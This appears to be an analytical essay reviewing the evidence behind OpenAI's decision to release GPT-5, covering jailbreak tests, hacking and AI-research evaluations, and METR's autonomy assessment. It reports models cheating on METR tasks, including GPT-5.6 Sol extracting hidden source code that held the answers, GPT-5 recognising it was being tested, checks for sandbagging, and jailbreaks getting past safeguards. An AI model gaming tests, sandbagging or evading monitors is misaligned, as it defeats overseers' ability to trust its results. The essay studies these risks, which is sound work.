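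Davies cautions that these times are a rough measure, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But if a specialist can build a silent jailbreak in seven hours, about one working day, OpenAI has only that day to catch them building it, even if the rest of the project takes the weeks or months that OpenAI's threat model assumes.

### What journalists found

*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, October 2025) reported on tests of one simple jailbreak against several OpenAI models. The reporters asked about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, explosives and other dangerous subjects.

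| Model | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI's monitoring. GPT-5-mini is more relevant here because ChatGPT switched users to a mini model when they reached their usage limits. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

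The 49% figure looks inconsistent with OpenAI's own tests, but the two are hard to compare. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered the biologists' difficult prompts safely 93.6% of the time, slightly more often than the full gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts from an earlier campaign, while NBC News used a trick that happened to work. NBC News also doesn't give a separate rate for biology. Much of what it asked about lay outside the biological safeguards, and the British institute had found jailbreaking much easier on other subjects.

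It is also unclear which mini model NBC News tested. If the dangerous biology answers came from gpt-5-thinking-mini, the monitor missed them. If they came from gpt-5-main-mini, which OpenAI did not list among the monitored models, they may not have been monitored at all. In either case, the strength of the refusals in these tests depended heavily on which model answered.

A successful jailbreak does not necessarily produce a usable recipe. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. Individual steps often seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. Batalis did not review GPT-5-mini's answers, so the 49% figure measures how often the model complied, not how dangerous its answers were. OpenAI said that such requests violate its policies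 and that it constantly refines its models to address these risks. NBC News withheld the jailbreak prompt because OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal published evidence about real users, drawn partly from current and former employees of AI companies. The newspaper found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible, real-world danger.

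The accounts of this investigation do not establish how many of the answers came from GPT-5, which was available for only part of that summer. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Its category of high-risk dual-use biology covers self-replicating agents, which poisons are not, so the safeguards may have treated many of those questions differently from questions about a virus. The bans show that OpenAI could find people who asked openly, but some of them had already received their answers before they were banned.

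The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the same investigation, reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release and that OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. That concern is legitimate, since the safeguards could block many harmless questions. The Decoder doesn't explain the lower rating or report whether it led OpenAI to relax any safeguards.

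## Tests of hacking and of automating AI research

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology, which made biological safeguards mandatory. It judged the GPT-5 models to be below High in its other two Tracked Categories, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so its framework required no equivalent safeguards there. The capability tests therefore mattered more in these two categories, where OpenAI relied on the model being unable to do the harm, than in biology, where it assumed the model could be dangerous and relied on safeguards. If a test had missed an ability in either category, the company might have released the model without enough protection. The models did have ordinary safety training, and Microsoft's red team found that gpt-5-thinking typically refused to write ready-to-use attack code when asked outright.

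### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges in areas such as websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works by taking it apart). An in-house expert sorted them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. At the upper two levels, a solution had to combine at least two steps and could not come straight from a textbook. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed.

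OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 has a pass@12 of about 46%. This measure suits a safety test because an attacker can often try again. But an unreliable model can still score well, and in a real network each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

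Even on this measure, gpt-5-thinking was no better than its predecessors. ChatGPT agent did best on the collegiate challenges and o3 on the professional ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later gave GPT-5's capture-the-flag score as 27%. OpenAI wrote that it compared the results with thresholds under its framework, but did not say what the thresholds were. The models' training data may have included solutions to some of these public challenges. That would have raised their scores, so it does not weaken the case that GPT-5 was below High.

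### Five simulated networks

OpenAI's second test, the cyber range, is closer to a real attack. The model has to reach a goal inside a simulated computer network by making a plan and exploiting several weaknesses in turn. For GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the range from two scenarios to five, rating four "light" and one "medium". The medium scenario, an attack on an online shop, required both deep expertise and a longer chain of steps. Each model got 30 attempts at each scenario with little more than the goal. OpenAI also tested each model with a rough plan as a hint.

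gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios unaided. With hints, it occasionally solved two of the light ones, slightly better than o3 but worse than ChatGPT agent. Thirty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt. ChatGPT agent had failed one of the light scenarios 16 times out of 16 in July, but when OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 comparison, it succeeded once. A model with a one-in-30 success rate would fail 16 times in a row more often than not.

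The scenarios were easier than the attacks in OpenAI's definition of High, which involve "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the simulated networks had no defences or monitoring that might disrupt an attack, and fewer distractions than a real network. Failure on the range is therefore stronger evidence than success would have been, because a model that cannot break into an undefended network in 30 attempts is unlikely to automate attacks on defended ones.

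### Why the smaller model did better

The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one light scenario unaided, in two of its 30 attempts. A random 12 of those attempts would include at least one success 65% of the time, so the model's pass@12 score is 65% even though it succeeded in only 7% of attempts. The difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. The gap was clearer with hints. The mini model then solved that scenario consistently and two other light ones a few times, and it was the first OpenAI model to solve the online shop.

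OpenAI thinks the mini model probably did better because gpt-5-thinking typically produced shorter solutions. If so, the test measured persistence as well as skill, and the larger model may have been able to go further but stopped too early. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and an attacker could do it by telling the model to keep going or writing software that restarts it whenever it stops. OpenAI's framework requires its tests to approximate what such an attacker could achieve, and the mini model's lead suggests that they fell short for gpt-5-thinking. The mini model's training may also have suited these tasks better. OpenAI could have checked its explanation by making gpt-5-thinking work for longer, but it reported no such experiment.

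OpenAI judged the mini model to be below High too, so the classification did not depend on the larger model's weaker score. The one scenario the mini model solved unaided required little depth, and it needed considerable help with the others. Still, the best range results came from a mini model, the kind ChatGPT switched free users to when they reached their usage limits.

Later results also suggest that how long a model can work affects its hacking scores. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, can condense its earlier work when it reaches the limit on how much text it can process at once, and then continue. OpenAI let it do this up to ten times, and it scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, compared with GPT-5's 27%. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, made little use of this feature in its own tests and found the model about as capable as GPT-5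 or slightly weaker. OpenAI and Irregular used different challenges, so the contrast is only suggestive. OpenAI could not simply have switched the feature on for GPT-5, because it had trained the newer model to work this way.

### Pattern Labs' assessment

Pattern Labs tested gpt-5-thinking on in-house challenges in avoiding detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had 50 turns per challenge and several attempts at each.

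| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 8 of 14 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 |

In Pattern Labs' tests, GPT-5's average success rate was 51% for avoiding detection, 49% for network attacks and 35% for software flaws. Pattern Labs found a clear improvement over o3, including on several challenges that o3 had failed, whereas OpenAI's own tests had shown the two models about equal. OpenAI's cyber range was too hard to show small gains, since both models scored zero on it without hints.

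Pattern Labs concluded that gpt-5-thinking would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. It found that the model could neither automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets nor enable attackers to find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. Those are the two ways a model can reach the High level under OpenAI's framework.

This conclusion rested mainly on the four hard challenges, which is a very small sample. A model able to solve half of all such challenges would still fail four in a row about 6% of the time. In November, OpenAI reported different totals for GPT-5, which had solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones. But the testers' observations also support the conclusion. Irregular wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to act on it, either doubting that it would work or pursuing a simpler idea that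 failed. Such a model is hard to use for large-scale attacks, even if it occasionally solves a difficult problem.

The definition of High may be too narrow, because a skilled team can benefit from a model that cannot run an attack alone. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a real intrusion campaign, GTG-1002, in which people chose the targets and made the key decisions while an AI model helped with much of the remaining work. In November 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company consider ways of assessing cyber harm other than the two in its framework. OpenAI published no trial comparing human attackers with and without GPT-5.

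### Automating AI research

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a mid-career engineering assistant would. OpenAI sees this as a sign that AI research may be starting to accelerate. At the Critical level, AI would do the research by itself. One sign would be that, for several months, a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it did in 2024.

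The category for automating AI research mattered less to the decision whether to give GPT-5 to free users. For a model rated High in this category, OpenAI's guidelines list only stronger security controls, whereas for biology and cybersecurity they also list safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI ran six tests and concluded that gpt-5-thinking did not meet its High thresholds. These four are the closest to AI research:

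| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees | gpt-5-thinking ranked first |
| PaperBench | Replicate ten AI research papers from scratch | gpt-5-thinking ranked first |
| MLE-bench | Win at least a bronze medal in 30 machine-learning competitions | ChatGPT agent, 9% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnose 20 problems that had held up OpenAI's own work | gpt-5-thinking, 2% |

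The last test is the most revealing. Each of its 20 problems had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. Some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The model received the code and records from the original runs and had to explain what had gone wrong. Its score of 2% is less than half a problem out of 20, so OpenAI must have averaged repeated attempts. A capable mid-career engineer would presumably do much better, so this result is far below any plausible threshold. The 9% score on MLE-bench, where gpt-5-thinking scored below ChatGPT agent, is also far below one.

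The results on OpenAI PRs and PaperBench are harder to interpret. OpenAI stated no pass mark for these or any of the other self-improvement tests, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to passing. Both tests also leave out part of a researcher's job. In OpenAI PRs, a person describes a change to OpenAI's code (a pull request) and hidden tests check whether the model's version works, so the model does not have to decide what is worth changing. In PaperBench, the model replicates existing papers, so the question and method are already chosen. The graders split the replication work into small tasks, 8,316 in the full set of 20 papers, so a model can earn credit without replicating a whole paper.

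The remaining two tests cover general software engineering. In one, SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in existing software from a written description. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. A model can evidently be good at fixing problems described to it and still almost always fail to find the cause of a new one.

OpenAI summarised the results as "modest improvement across all of our self-improvement evaluations". The improvement must be relative to o3 or other older models, because ChatGPT agent still scored highest on MLE-bench and on SWE-Lancer, the other software test.

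None of the six tests measured how much more OpenAI's researchers could do with the model's help, which is what the threshold describes. OpenAI could have compared its staff's work with and without GPT-5, but it published no such comparison. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical threshold because OpenAI never defines a generational improvement in a way that anyone could measure. The High threshold has a similar problem, since OpenAI does not explain how to calculate what an extra engineer adds.

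Even so, the evidence that GPT-5 was below High in this category is convincing. The model failed nearly all of the problems most like those OpenAI's researchers face, and METR, which assessed autonomy separately, thought it was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold. Slightly underestimating the model would also have mattered less here than in biology. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who usually criticizes the company's thresholds, considered this one low enough that models below it were not frightening.

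### Twelve months later

OpenAI's judgement on cybersecurity was reasonable for GPT-5, but newer models soon became more capable. By November 2025, OpenAI had removed one of the five range scenarios, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved the other four, all of which GPT-5 failed in the same comparison. OpenAI still placed the newer model below the High threshold because it was not consistent enough for large-scale attacks, but expected its models to cross that threshold soon.

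On Irregular's hardest private challenges, the average success rate of leading models rose from nearly zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn, partly because of better supporting software. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of the six hard challenges in Irregular's assessment for OpenAI, so the progress was uneven or depended heavily on the test setup. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company by itself in two of the UK AI Security Institute's ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model had finished it until Anthropic's Mythos did a few weeks earlier.

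On 6 August 2026, nearly a year after GPT-5's release, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company treated both models in that update, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in cybersecurity as well as biology. The safety of free access therefore now depended on safeguards for hacking too. Sol solved 97% of 63 capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. OpenAI still placed both models below High in self-improvement, although it did not repeat the self-improvement tests for the August versions because Sol's capabilities were similar to the July release's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

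## METR's assessment of autonomy

OpenAI's self-improvement tests measured whether GPT-5 could do separate pieces of an AI researcher's job. METR, which assessed the model's autonomy, looked for signs that AI systems might escape human control. It examined three risks, two of which METR defined more fully in a November 2025 report on the later model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- Automated AI research would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they are without AI, or otherwise set off a very rapid growth in AI capabilities.
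- Rogue replication would mean that an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people, holds on to them and evades shutdown.
- Strategic deception or sabotage would mean that the model significantly misleads researchers about its abilities, for instance by sandbagging, or undermines further AI development.

According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR tentatively concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up researchers that much, to be capable of rogue replication, or to be able to mislead or sabotage in this way. METR also forecast that these conclusions, which held "with some margin", would probably still hold after a further improvement no greater than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

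METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up in research is much higher than OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving each researcher a mid-career engineering assistant. A model that tripled the pace of research would fall well short of METR's threshold but might pass OpenAI's. METR's finding therefore only weakly supports OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5 was below High.

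### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can keep working.

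METR first measures how long people take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took on the task while checking it.

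The model then attempts the same tasks, using software that lets it operate a computer. In 2025 there were 170 tasks, ranging from single steps that take seconds to projects that take more than a day. METR plots the model's success against human completion times and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for short tasks towards zero for long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

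If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, this gives one half. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the formula for the 80% horizon that METR (2026) published in a note on its modelling assumptions:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed 50% of the time at tasks that take a human 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 26 minutes. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length through those two points has a slope (β) of about 0.83. On that curve, the model would succeed at roughly 90% of ten-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

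GPT-5's success varied more from task to task than the curve suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it could reliably do some fairly long tasks, even though its average success rate at that length was close to 50%.

### GPT-5's result and the checks on it

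OpenAI reported a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 15 minutes for gpt-5-thinking, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR's later documents give GPT-5 a horizon two or three minutes longer than OpenAI reported.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a new random sample from its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the model's attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The intervals for GPT-5 and o3 overlap heavily. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both models, so the comparison between them is more certain than the overlap suggests.

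In a safety assessment, the important error would be underestimating what a model can do. A test can lead to this error if its remaining unsolved tasks are broken, because even a more capable model couldn't score higher. METR examined GPT-5's failures and found at least seven tasks that the model never solved and that METR was confident were beyond its ability.

METR also found tasks that really were faulty, such as ones that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. In its November report, METR recalculated the results without seven problematic tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, to a little under three hours. METR called this procedure highly biased because METR had looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. The increase is still much smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate.

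Cheating can distort the result in the other direction. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR counts clear cases as failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating". OpenAI's summary mentions that METR found such cases but gives no count or alternative estimate of the time horizon. A few cheating runs can change the horizon by an hour. When METR disqualified 14 of 385 runs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

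As a simpler check, METR gave GPT-5 two much longer tasks, each of which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was to write a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was to build a text-based adventure game from a specification. GPT-5 failed all five attempts at both. Two tasks are a tiny sample, but the failures are consistent with the fitted curve, which gives a success rate of about 14% on 20-hour tasks.

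### Whether the model could have hidden its ability

None of these checks would detect a model that deliberately failed. METR therefore looked for signs of such sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI let METR read in some of the assessments. METR used a monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini to review 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

OpenAI's summary doesn't give the monitor's accuracy. According to METR, a later monitor based on GPT-5 caught 79% of a set of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the o4-mini monitor was similarly accurate, it would have been very unlikely to miss sandbagging in many of the 789 runs, provided the model wrote down what it was doing. It is harder to know whether the model would have done so. METR also found stretches of non-standard language in GPT-5's reasoning, which could make some of it difficult to interpret.

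METR staff read the model's reasoning themselves and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the environment as the "well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge". In other runs it named the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

A model would need to recognise a test in order to sandbag only when watched, but it might instead use that knowledge to try for a higher score. METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It thought that doing so consistently, without leaving traces, was probably far beyond current models.

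METR's reasoning risks being circular, because it judged the model too weak to fake its results partly on the basis of those weak results. In November, METR addressed this by citing evidence the tested model could not have influenced, such as the record of earlier models and what the developer expected given the training compute. GPT-5's horizon was also in line with the existing trend, so if the model were hiding a great deal of ability, it would have had to be a sudden leap beyond o3. This makes large-scale sandbagging unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against slight sandbagging.

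### From a time horizon to low risk

A two-hour time horizon is not a direct measure of rogue replication or the speed of AI research. METR gave its fullest explanation of how it reasons from time horizons to these outcomes in its November report, where it applied that reasoning to models more capable than GPT-5.

If AI researchers still have to spend a tenth of the time a job used to take, they can be at most ten times faster, even if the AI does everything else instantly. METR argued that in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A speed-up beyond tenfold would therefore require almost full automation with little oversight, and nobody could safely leave engineering to a model that fails a third of hour-long tasks.

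METR argued that rogue replication would require a model to run complex operations while fraud investigators and police tried to stop it, which demands much more reliability than a coding test. A single mistake could expose the model. The 26-minute horizon at 80% success is therefore more relevant than the two-hour one, and even 80% would be poor for an operation with many steps.

METR also believes that models do better on its tasks than in ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. It noted that agents able to solve many hour-long programming challenges had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a randomised trial described in METR's 2025 progress report, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although they thought the tools had made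 them faster.

That trial was good evidence in August 2025 but soon went out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models did speed developers up materially. METR could no longer measure the effect reliably, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from time horizons. METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, from people it recruited largely through its own network and paid by the hour. When it compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty about the human times. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks have published solutions, which models may have seen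 in training.

These are serious faults in a measure of how well AI can replace professionals, but most of them are reassuring for the decision about GPT-5. If an expert would need 20 minutes for a "two-hour" task, or if the model had memorised some answers, GPT-5 was less capable than its horizon suggests and METR's conclusion was safer. Witkin's criticism is a bigger problem for precise forecasts, because errors that differ between short and long tasks would distort the growth rate.

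The weakest step in METR's argument is the one from time horizon to danger. Nobody had measured the horizon at which models begin to speed up research tenfold, so METR had to rely on judgment. In November it judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either catastrophe. GPT-5's horizon was far enough below 20 hours that METR's conclusion would hold even if METR had made a large error.

METR's conclusion about sabotage is harder to support in this way. A model might sabotage a project with a few small changes to code, even if it couldn't sustain the effort needed to run a laboratory or evade the police. METR covered general sabotage of AI companies in its GPT-5 assessment, using the evidence available in three weeks. It left this risk out of its November assessment three months later. METR said that it had become harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing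 assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

### What METR had to take on trust

A tester who can only send requests to a model can't see how the company trained it. METR therefore asked OpenAI about the facts that could make its results misleading, using what it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's system card summarises the answers:

| What METR's conclusions assume | What OpenAI told METR |
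|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage was not a large jump | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training computation, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
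| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

The argument depends heavily on these answers. If training had penalised the model for writing about deception, the clean review of 789 runs would mean little. If OpenAI had an internal tool that doubled the model's horizon, METR's estimate would be for a weaker system than the one OpenAI's staff were using.

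METR did not check the answers itself. It said so explicitly about the nearly identical list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, writing that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true. Several answers also describe only what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could sincerely report that it knew of no better technique even if it had not looked hard for one. It already had some reason to think, from its own hacking tests, that it was not eliciting the full capabilities of gpt-5-thinking.

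Even unverified answers were better than none, because they publicly committed OpenAI to specific claims that later evidence or employees could contradict. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also warned that models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including having testers train the models further to reveal hidden abilities.

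METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which limited what it could do. It says a time-horizon evaluation alone typically takes at least one or two weeks, because runs fail, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspected cheating. The schedule for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was tighter. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

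METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its report on the November evaluation, which it carried out under a non-disclosure agreement. By an informal understanding, the teams checked only for confidential information, and METR said it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5 evaluation doesn't include the terms, but METR (2026) described the same right of approval when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

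This right mattered most for evidence from the private reasoning and OpenAI's answers, which outsiders could not check by repeating the evaluation. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that depended on that evidence. It could only have delayed an alarming time horizon result, because METR can measure a model's time horizon through public access after release and publish the result freely. AI companies, including OpenAI, also give METR free access and computing credits, which is another reason for it to stay on good terms with them.

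By late 2026 the arrangements had changed. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and readers knew that evidence was missing but couldn't examine it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations would work on site, with agreed procedures for publication and for settling disputes.

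### How much room the margin left

METR's fourth conclusion was that the other three would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement raised the time horizon from 90 to 135 minutes, a factor of 1.5. Another increase by the same factor would raise it to about 3 hours 20 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in *d* × log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58*d*, months. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured over the long term, the margin would last only about four months. At the more recent doubling time of four months, it would last a little over two.

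The wording also limits the margin's usefulness, because it covers a next model that is not much better than GPT-5 but does not specify when a model would fall outside it. METR recognised this as a form of circularity and in November switched to forecasting over six months of calendar time.

Later measurements showed that METR's margin was smaller than the error in its estimate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the results using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, a factor of 1.55. That revision was larger than the originally measured increase from o3 to GPT-5, which METR had used to define its margin. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 121 minutes, so the increase between the two models was closer to a factor of 1.8.

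The revised figure lies inside the interval METR gave at release, so it is consistent with the original estimate. It is also less than a fifth of the 20 hours that METR considered insufficient for catastrophe, and the top of the new interval is only eight hours. This gap supports METR's conclusion better than the promised margin did, but METR did not publish the 20-hour judgement until November.

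### Later models against the forecast

GPT-5's successors soon passed the margin. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives METR's February figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's April result for GPT-5.4. The trade publication R&D World reported METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

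| OpenAI model | METR's result | 50% horizon | Multiple of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 6.6 h | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 h | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 h | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h, not robust | 3.2 |

Each multiple compares a model's horizon with GPT-5's on the same set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. The last two multiples are approximate because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was within the margin, but GPT-5.2 slightly exceeded it, even if the step from o3 was 1.8. METR's August conclusion therefore no longer covered GPT-5.2, though exceeding the margin did not make the model dangerous.

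By then METR had a newer forecast, from November, which gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR projected growth from a range of estimates of past growth rates and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, and took the 97.5th percentile. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before release. It assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computation.

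GPT-5.4's time horizon of 5.7 hours was less than half of this limit. If METR had counted the model's cheating as success, the result would have been 13 hours, just under the limit. The forecast seems to have held for the OpenAI models METR measured, though on a different set of tasks. The check is incomplete because METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also released that spring.

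The limit looks less cautious when other companies are included. According to akimakimov, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February 2026, two months before the forecast's target date. METR had made no forecast for Anthropic, and that figure predates the March correction. Still, a competitor's model had exceeded what METR considered close to the worst case for OpenAI, with no known break of the kind METR had excluded.

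In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when discarding those runs, and more than 270 hours when counting them as success. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

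Even so, METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, R&D World reported. More direct evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

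METR's August 2025 judgement on automated research was right by a wide margin. A doubling of overall progress is not directly comparable with a tenfold speed-up of researchers, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. But if models with several times GPT-5's time horizon had roughly doubled the pace of progress, it is very unlikely that GPT-5 could have sped up researchers tenfold.

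### Testing too late to prevent internal risks

METR's most important criticism, which OpenAI included in the system card, was that if METR had found significant risks, "the most opportune time to implement mitigations would have already passed" by the time it received access.

None of the three risks depends on a public release, so cancelling the launch would not have prevented them. OpenAI's own researchers would be the ones using a model to speed up AI research, and they could do so as soon as it worked. A model capable of sabotage could damage the company's code during internal use. A thief who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run it without OpenAI's safeguards whether or not ChatGPT users had it.

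The Preparedness Framework had the same gap, because OpenAI required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. METR suggested either assessing these risks before or during training, or leaving enough margin at each assessment to cover the models that follow. For GPT-5, METR could use only the second approach, with a margin equal to two to four months of progress.

The timing also limits the relevance of METR's work to free access. Its findings are good evidence that OpenAI could build and use GPT-5 without serious risk from automated research or rogue replication. Adding hundreds of millions of users hardly changes those risks, but it multiplies the opportunities for misuse, which METR did not assess in this work.

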